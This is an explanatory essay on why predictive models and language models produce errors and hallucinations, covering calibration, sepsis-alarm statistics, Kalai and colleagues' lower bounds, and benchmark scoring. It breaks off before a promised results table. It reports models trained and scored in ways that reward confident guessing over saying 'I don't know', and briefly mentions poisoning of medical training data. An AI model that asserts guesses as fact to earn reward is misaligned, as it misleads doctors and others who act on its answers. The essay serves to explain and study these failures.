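# Hallucination and Statistical Error in AI Predictions Used for Safety-Critical Decisions

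## What does a predictive AI system produce, and when is its output a hallucination?

A predictive model is a computer program that learns from past data to assign probabilities to outcomes, labels or the next word of a text. Examples include the risk scores that hospitals use to identify patients in danger and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train all of them in roughly the same way, by adjusting the model until it gives high probability to the data they have collected. What is probable given those data is often true, but not always, and any wrong output is a prediction error. A hallucination is one kind of prediction error, which is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a generative model (one that produces new text, images or records) presents as fact. Prediction errors, including hallucinations, matter most where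 people act on an output before anyone can check it, as can happen in medicine, military work and transport.

### Prediction as a set of probabilities

A hospital might use a model that estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next day. In its simplest form, the model multiplies each measurement (age, heart rate, white-cell count) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights come from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known. For one patient, the output might be 0.04. To decide when a nurse should go to the bedside, the hospital has to choose a threshold, say 0.10, above which the system raises an alarm. Two hospitals with the same model could reasonably choose different thresholds.

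A language model does much the same over a far longer list of outcomes. It assigns a probability to every token it could add next, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, put it at about three-quarters of an English word. A separate step then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step: p(w₁) × p(w₂ given w₁) × p(w₃ given w₁ and w₂), and so on.

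Because of the random step, a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, gives a medical example. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes output the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D), although the instructions were identical. The reader of a generated sentence normally sees only the words that were drawn, without the degree of doubt that a doctor sees in a reading of 0.04 on a ward monitor.

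### What training optimises

The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Training usually raises it, in practice by lowering an equivalent quantity called the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each observed outcome in the training data.

Suppose the training data contain ten medical notes that begin "The patient is allergic to". The next word is "penicillin" in six of them, "latex" in three and "aspirin" in one. Three candidate models would score as follows, using natural logarithms.

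| Probability of penicillin / latex / aspirin | Likelihood of the ten notes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.000094 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.000126 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.000000009 | 1.85 |

For the model in the top row, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 on each penicillin note, −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on each latex note and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 on the aspirin note, and the average over the ten notes is 0.93. The middle row has the lowest loss that any set of probabilities can reach on these notes, because it matches the observed frequencies exactly. The near-certain model in the bottom row has a high loss because the loss rises steeply when a model gives a very low probability to the word that occurs. If the model gave that word a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite. For the sepsis model, which has two outcomes, the same loss is −ln p for a patient who develops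 sepsis and −ln(1 − p) for one who doesn't.

Suppose the best of these models receives a new patient, drawn from the same mix, with no other information about her. If the software always picks the most probable word, it writes "penicillin" and is wrong for 40% of such patients. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it is wrong for 54%. These errors occur even though the model fits its data perfectly, because nothing in its input distinguishes this patient from the others. More context would help, and real models get a great deal of it. But the loss measures agreement with the training text, which leads the model to true answers only to the extent that the text and the context contain the truth.

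At the end of this stage, a language model is a base model, which continues text. Sharpton and colleagues point out that it has no mechanism for checking a claim against reality and no access to anything outside its training data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers guide further adjustments to the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that reducing hallucination is often one of the goals of post-training. Companies then commonly connect the assistant to web search, document retrieval and other tools. These help, but an assistant that retrieves the right document can still misreport what is in it. A result about base models therefore doesn't automatically apply to the product a doctor or an analyst uses.

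### What counts as a hallucination

For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

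Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the prompt or the source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a company exceeded analysts' expectations, when the source article reports revenue of $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, as when a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

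Unfaithfulness to a source and falsehood about the world can occur separately. A summary that adds a true fact missing from its source is unfaithful but correct, while a faithful summary of a mistaken medical record is false about the patient. Anyone who has the source can detect an unfaithful summary by comparing the two, but detecting a false claim about the world requires an independent authority. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a false summary of patient reports could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Doctors may not notice the error, because the summary is meant to save them from reading the reports.

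An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, overlaps with this one and causes some confusion. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. Extrinsic hallucinations were originally defined as statements that the source neither supports nor refutes, and they may be true. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and does not count an answer that is wrong only because the world has since changed. That exclusion is sensible for studying the model, but it makes no difference to a pharmacist who acts on a superseded dose.

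Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. The evaluator chooses a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), decides which source takes precedence when sources conflict, breaks the output into separate claims, and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. Published rates are hard to compare because researchers can make these choices differently. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation may count that as a hallucination, and a researcher on question answering may not. Long answers also have more chances to fail than short ones, because one false claim is enough.

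Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it must, because "I'm not sure, but maybe X" warns the reader, unlike a flat assertion. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident error from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the audit alone is reason to check whether a reported hallucination rate includes hedged answers. For safety-critical decisions, it seems right to count only confident errors as hallucinations.

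Some researchers criticize the term "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories produced without intent to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects that all three words presuppose a mind.

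"Confabulation" is also a less practical term than "hallucination" because it is less common and its users disagree on what it covers. NIST applies it to the whole category. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random draw. The sotorasib error is a confabulation under this last definition but not under Kim's.

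### Why a wrong risk score is something else

If the patient with a sepsis score of 0.04 develops sepsis that night and no alarm has sounded, the system has missed a case. The miss is a prediction error, though it's harder to say whether the score itself was wrong, since about four in a hundred patients with a true risk of 4% do fall ill. It isn't a hallucination, because the model produced only the score it was designed to produce, and its output included no statement about her that a colleague could compare with the chart. If a language model had written "blood cultures negative" in her notes when nobody had taken blood, that would be a hallucination.

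Some outputs are borderline. A chatbot's statement that "her risk of sepsis is 4%" can be tested over many patients. Liu and colleagues include falsifiable statements like this in their definition but exclude vague ones such as "sepsis is unlikely".

The missed alarm and the invented blood test both arose because patterns in past data favoured an output that was wrong for the case at hand, and nothing in either output distinguished it from a correct one. Kalai and colleagues also link the two kinds of error mathematically, deriving a lower limit on a language model's rate of false output from its error rate on an ordinary yes-or-no classification task. One kind of error can also lead to the other. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* examines how invented patient records affect models that predict patient outcomes.

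### Calibration, and counting alarms

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her 10% and 80% forecasts. A weaker requirement is only that her average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

Minimising cross-entropy tends to produce calibration. In the allergy notes example, a model that gave "penicillin" a probability of 0.7 when the true share was 0.6 could lower its loss by moving towards 0.6, so training pushes it there. This tendency can weaken once developers optimise for something else. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, now an old model, on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched how often its answers were correct well, but the match was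 poorer after reinforcement learning.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. A hospital needs to know how well the model separates patients who will fall ill from those who won't, which it measures by counting alarms. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 patients, 2% of whom develop sepsis.

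| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags (180 of 200, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (8,820 of 9,800, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct (180 of 1,160, or under 16%). A nurse who answers these alarms will find more than five false ones for every real case, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

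So few alarms are correct because sepsis is rare. If the same system were used on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, 69% of its alarms would be correct. A positive predictive value from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the value at another with a different mix of patients. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Lowering the alarm threshold detects more true cases but adds false alarms, and no threshold avoids this trade-off. For a language model, the closest counterpart to positive predictive value is the share of its assertions that are true, which can improve if the model asserts less.

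### What makes a decision safety-critical

How much error is tolerable depends on its consequences. Kalai and colleagues remark that an invented acronym is less harmful than an invented capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating the lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. A decision is safety-critical when a mistake can cause severe harm, such as death or serious injury, and there is little time to notice and correct it. A doctor can revise the diagnosis of a slow disease a week later, but may have only hours if the patient has sepsis. A commander with a generated report that misstates a ship's cargo may have even less time.

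In safety-critical decisions, individual errors matter as well as the average error rate. An online shop can judge its recommendation software by average sales, because a bad suggestion costs almost nothing and good ones make up for it. In a hospital, a correct alarm for one patient does not make up for a missed case in another. If a system makes a million decisions and gets 99.9% of them right, a thousand are wrong, and you can't tell from the average which ones they are or whether they affect the patients with the most to lose.

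The term "safety-critical" describes the decision rather than the software. The same assistant, running the same model, can draft a party invitation and a medication list equally fluently. Sharpton and colleagues therefore advise researchers to match their checking to the consequence of an error, how easily they can verify the output, and their own expertise in the subject, which assumes that they have time to check.

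## Why does a language model trained on true statements still produce false ones?

A base model fitted to text that contains mistakes will reproduce some of them, but removing the mistakes would not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues (preprint, September 2025; *Nature*, April 2026) assume a training text with no false statements and prove that a base model fitted to it should still produce some.

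The result needs a proof because some programs never make false statements, such as one that answers "I don't know" to every question or one that copies random passages from an error-free text. Both are useless as language models because training aims for a model that assigns high probability to any text from the same source, including text outside the training data. A model whose probabilities matched the source exactly would also make no errors, but developers would need a prohibitive amount of text to fit it.

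### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging, yes or no, whether a given statement is valid. Writing is harder because the model has to avoid every invalid statement it might produce. They show that a language model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging.

To make this exact, call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible but false ones E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Half of the items in the judging test come from the true text, in proportion to how often each occurs there, and the other half are random picks from E. The language model can act as the judge because it gives every statement a probability. A probability above 1/|E| counts as the answer "valid", and anything lower counts as "invalid". Then:

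error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the true text those statements make up.

Suppose that only 100 people exist, that every statement has the form "Mia was born on 1 April", and that the source mentions each person equally often. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 false ones, 364 for each person. The training text covers 80 people. A reasonable model gives each of those 80 true statements a probability of 1/100. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 20 people, so each of those statements gets 1/36,500. This is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. Valid statements make up half the test,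 and the judge wrongly rejects a fifth of them, so its error rate is 10%. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or 0.3%, and δ is zero, because the 80 memorised statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the source. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of 19.7% for the model's writing. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses a date 20% of the time and 364 of every 365 guesses are wrong.

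The proof treats the statements above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the judge wrongly accepts every false statement. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. If these make up a share b of the true text, they make up b/2 of the test. If δ is small, the model also gives a total probability of about b to everything below the threshold. Valid statements can have very little of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them and none has more than 1/|E|. False statements must have the rest, which is at least b − |V|/|E| − δ. Since b is twice the judge's error below the threshold, adding the two parts gives the formula.

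The argument applies to any system that developers fit to a distribution of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time or uses the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. It becomes uninformative when there are only as many false statements as valid ones, as with true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for those questions.

### Why training keeps miscalibration small

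A model can escape the bound only if δ is large, as it is for the copying program. In the 100-person example, the program puts all of its probability on 80 statements that make up 80% of the source, so δ is 0.2 and the formula guarantees nothing. But the program gives zero probability to the other 20 true statements, so its cross-entropy loss on fresh text from the source is infinite.

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimising the loss removes this kind of gap in general. They multiply the model's probability for every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model's total probability above the threshold is P and the source's is Q, the loss changes by ln(1 − P + sP) − Q ln s. The slope at s = 1 is P − Q, whose absolute value is δ. If P is 0.85 and Q is 0.80, the slope is 0.05, and an s slightly below 1 would lower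 the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero, provided it is flexible enough to make an adjustment this crude.

One weakness of the argument is that it concerns the average loss over everything the source could produce, while developers train on a finite sample of it. A model that overfits its sample could have a large δ. But a small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability, and so has learned nothing about the language, has a δ of zero. An auditor with access to the training text can also estimate δ by comparing how often training passages and the model's outputs exceed the threshold.

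In this theorem, "calibration" refers to how closely a model's likelihood of writing certain statements matches how common they are in the source. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does is miscalibrated in this sense, even if every confidence level it reports to the user is accurate.

### Facts that appear once

The judge's error rate depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. For facts like birthdays, the error rate depends on how much of the source is missing from the training text, which seems impossible to know from that text alone.

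The probability that the next observation will be something new is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of things that occur exactly once. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species. She should put the chance that her next catch belongs to a new species at about 12%, because each of those 12 would have been a new species if she had caught it last, and the order of the catches is arbitrary.

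Kalai and Vempala extended this to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), showing that a calibrated model should state falsehoods at roughly the Good-Turing rate or higher. They also showed that this minimum can't be raised much, because a calibrated program that memorises the facts in its training data and otherwise emits random unseen statements states falsehoods no more often than that. Their setting had no questions and no way to say "I don't know", and the 2025 and 2026 papers add both.

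The estimate is now a singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Refusals don't count as answers. If the training data give Einstein's birthday 900 times and the birthdays of 100 other people once each, the singleton rate is 100/1,000, or 10%, even though 100 of the 101 birthdays appear only once.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, so that no answer gives a clue to any other. "I don't know" is always valid. If N is the number of training examples and W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with a probability of at least 99%:

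error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The preprint and the *Nature* version have the same formula. In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues derive it from a more general one in which the third term is 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N and γ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Setting γ to 1% and rounding up gives the 35 in the formula.

The main step of the proof concerns questions that the training data never answer. The trained model can't depend on those answers, so we can treat them as if they were picked after training ended. Whichever dates the judge then accepts or rejects, it is wrong on average for half of the test items about these questions. Doubling that half gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The errors in the theorem are therefore on facts that the model never saw. The singletons, which are the facts it saw once, only indicate how many unseen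 facts there are, and the model may have memorised every singleton.

For birthdays W is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives these guarantees.

| Training examples | Finite-sample term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a fair approximation for billions of examples, but the lower bound they have proved for one million is well below 20%. The gap probably comes from the method of proof and not from an improvement in small models. At one million examples, the Good-Turing estimate is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points (with 99% probability), so the missing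 mass is close to 20%. A calibrated program that memorises what it can and guesses the rest would therefore be wrong about 20% of the time.

An average error rate of 20% also hides large differences between questions. The memorising program is never wrong about people in its training data, but when it gives a date for anyone else, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If real models behave roughly like this, a doctor who asks mostly about rare conditions will get wrong answers far more often than one who asks about common ones.

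Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text does little to prevent false statements, and the theorem already allows for such answers. Suppose the text answers 10% of birthday questions with "I don't know". For people whose birthdays aren't in the text, a calibrated model also answers "I don't know" 10% of the time and states a random date the other 90%. Refusals in the text reflect what its writers didn't know, which has little to do with what is missing from the model.

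### Causes other than missing facts

Language models are known to invent references to books and articles. The singleton rate doesn't explain this, because a published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, a CV and other papers' reference lists. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model itself is the cause, since a plain database filled from the same training text would store the titles more reliably.

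Letter counting is a clearer case of a model unsuited to its task. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two other assistants gave answers as high as 7. A language model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word out and counted correctly. The two DeepSeek models probably had similar training data, and if so, the data did not cause the error.

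More data may not help at all, as trigram models show. These models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. A trigram model given the beginnings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" must continue both the same way, because both end in "out of". If the two beginnings are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text its developers collect.

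Other tasks are too hard for any computer. If someone encrypts a message with a secure cipher, no efficient program can recover it without the key. A calibrated model trained on text in which people always answer such requests will output wrong decryptions nearly every time. Unfamiliar prompts, a form of distribution shift, also cause errors. The preprint gives the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare enough in the training text that some models answer it incorrectly.

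Finally, the training text can itself contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues mention but don't analyse formally. They cite a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Alber and colleagues on how vulnerable medical language models are to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants false statements in the training text. Any errors a model learns from its training text come on top of the minimum that the theorems give for clean text.

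The remedy for a false statement depends on its cause. Working step by step fixes mistakes in counting letters, where a web search is no help. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, but it may find the date by searching the web.

### Innovation in place of calibration

Even if calibration leads to hallucination, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid it, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They replace calibration with innovation, a simpler quantity they define as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data.

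They use Kalai and Vempala's setting, where a "fact" is any statement the source can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. They assume that there are at most K facts, a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact.

The training data is assumed to contain only facts, so a model can hallucinate only by producing a statement that isn't in it. If at most K of the U unseen statements are facts, any particular one has at most a K/U chance of being true. When U is much larger than K, a model that ever produces a new statement will therefore almost certainly produce false ones. Das and Srivastava also show that, with a probability of at least 1 − q, false statements receive at least 1 − K/(qU) of the probability the model gives to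 new statements. If K is a thousandth of U and q is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that this share is 98% or more.

A model can't avoid this by changing how it distributes probability over new statements. If it spreads its probability over many of them, nearly all are false because facts are so rare. If it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false too, because nothing in the data marks it as a fact. More training text doesn't change the result either. Under the same two assumptions, the original bound by Kalai and Vempala has an error term that grows with the size of the training data, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bound has no such term. More data may reduce a model's need to produce new statements, but as long as it produces them, it will hallucinate at a comparable rate.

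The experiments are small. Das and Srivastava first repeated a set-up that Miao and Kearns had designed to test Kalai and Vempala's theory. It uses 10,000 invented records, each with a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They trained simple models to predict each item from the few before it. Every new record the models produced was false, so innovation and hallucination were exactly equal. They concede that one might have expected this from data with no structure.

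Das and Srivastava's other experiment used 2,350 short customer reviews. They generated text with models of the same simple type, and then they and four language models judged whether each text could be a review. The share of text that was new and the share that the judges rejected rose and fell together. But judging whether a text could be a review only tests whether it makes sense, and a garbled sentence about a restaurant is quite different from a fluent sentence that gives the wrong dose. They say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. I expect it to be much weaker, because modern models routinely write sentences that are both new and true. Das and Srivastava try to allow for paraphrase by counting a statement as new only if its meaning is far enough from everything in the training data, but a true conclusion can be far in meaning from all of its premises.

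### When a missing fact can be inferred

The weakest assumption in these theorems is that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. It fails slightly even in the 100-person example. Once the training text has given Mia's birthday, the other 364 dates for her are certainly false, while each date for a person the text never mentions has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, about five times the average for all unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala allow for such differences with a factor r, here 5, and Das and Srivastava show that a weaker version of their own bound still holds. In this example, raising r from 1 to 5 lowers the minimum false share of new statements from 95% to 73% (both bounds hold with 95% probability).

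The assumption fails completely where a rule connects the facts. A training text may never contain the sum 3,417 + 2,208 = 5,625, but a model that has learned to add will give the right answer a far higher probability than the wrong ones. This makes the factor r enormous, so the bound guarantees nothing. The singleton theorem doesn't apply here either, because it requires answers to be independent of one another. Counting the sums that appear once in a text therefore wouldn't give a meaningful minimum error rate.

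The validity reduction doesn't share this problem. When the model has learned a rule, the judge makes few mistakes and the formula predicts few errors in writing. The singleton theorem is a special case for facts without a pattern, so anyone applying it has to identify which facts those are. In medicine, a model can often infer a drug's class from the ending of its name (names in "-pril" usually belong to ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure), but it can't infer the date of a patient's last operation from her age or diagnosis.

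A model may not infer a fact even when it follows from others. Kalai and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2024), who found that language models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". The theorems assume error-free text, a single way of writing each fact, and training questions that resemble the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The singleton rate can therefore overstate the minimum error rate for facts that follow from others, and can be far below the actual error rate for other facts.

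### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must give some false answers. Their proof concerns what computers can do in principle and uses a diagonal argument, a standard method in logic. They number all possible language models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

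The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on everyday errors. It shows that any model fails on some set of correct answers, but that set is constructed only to make models fail. Xu and his co-authors acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which would include birthdays and drug doses. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues make the related objection that a model may be wrong about infinitely many inputs that together have almost no chance of coming up.

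The theorem doesn't support some of the practical lessons that writers draw from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from it that models can't eliminate hallucination by their own means, such as step-by-step reasoning, and need document retrieval or human help. Retrieval is often a good idea, but the theorem applies equally to a language model with a retrieval system attached, because the combination is still a computer program.

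Another line of work studies the trade-off between producing only valid output and producing the full range of it. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a program that receives valid examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones, with no feedback on its mistakes. They prove that it can eventually do so without error, even if it never identifies the language. The program can make new statements without hallucinating by being cautious. For example, 4, 8 and 12 could come from the even numbers or the multiples of four. The program can safely continue with 16 and 20, but if it keeps to multiples of four, it will never produce 6, even if 6 is valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study how much valid output is lost this way. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, for broad classes of languages any model that goes beyond its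 training data will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and sums like 3 + 8, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their own theorem implies that it would be badly calibrated, but post-training can move a model away from the calibration that cross-entropy produces. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Three of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, and the company has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check that the example is correct.

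Much of the dispute is about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. Xu et al. require a model to match the correct answer, so they treat a refusal as just as wrong as a falsehood. For a patient, a refusal is very different from an invented dose, so it makes more sense to let models abstain. Nobody has shown that a model can answer every question and never be wrong, and the theorems give good reason to think that it can't.

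In the 100-person example, a model that gave dates for the 80 people in its training text and said "I don't know" about the other 20 would make no errors. To do this, it would have to tell the two groups apart. A database can check whether it contains a name, but a neural network keeps no list of what it has read. Post-training has to teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and most tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

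## Why do false answers survive later training, and can models learn to say they do not know?

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore one that says "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues call this scoring binary grading and prove that refusing is never the best choice under it, because a refusal always scores 0 and, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

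In post-training, developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model can earn a reward by guessing correctly but never by saying it does not know. Post-training removes many of a base model's errors, such as popular misconceptions, but this part of it gives the model no reason to stop guessing.

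### What the main tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. The ten include GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that gives no meaningful help, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a hallucination.

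Some less prominent tests do reward abstention. One question in a test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the description.

The review covers scoring rules but doesn't measure how much they shape the models that companies build. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026), a position paper that also calls for scoring abstentions separately, distinguishes training rewards from the scores used to rank finished models. Changing a benchmark's scoring changes the training rewards only if developers also train on that benchmark. Companies can also release a model that scores worse on accuracy, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows.

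In an article for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For the *Nature* paper, they ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the full set twice, first without scoring instructions and then with a statement that abstaining would earn nothing.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
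| OpenAI article, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI article, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature*, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature*, scoring not stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both comparisons where the scoring was not stated, but it also gives at least about three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy came from refusing more often, and there is no sign that it knew less. It also mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so only about 9%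 of the extra answers were right.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

A test can discourage guessing by taking off points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

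This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(An early version of the proposal listed the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for a refusal and none for a wrong answer.

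Error penalties are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty. When the question states the penalty, one model can do well under any penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

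They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to test whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows results without and then with the safeguard. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

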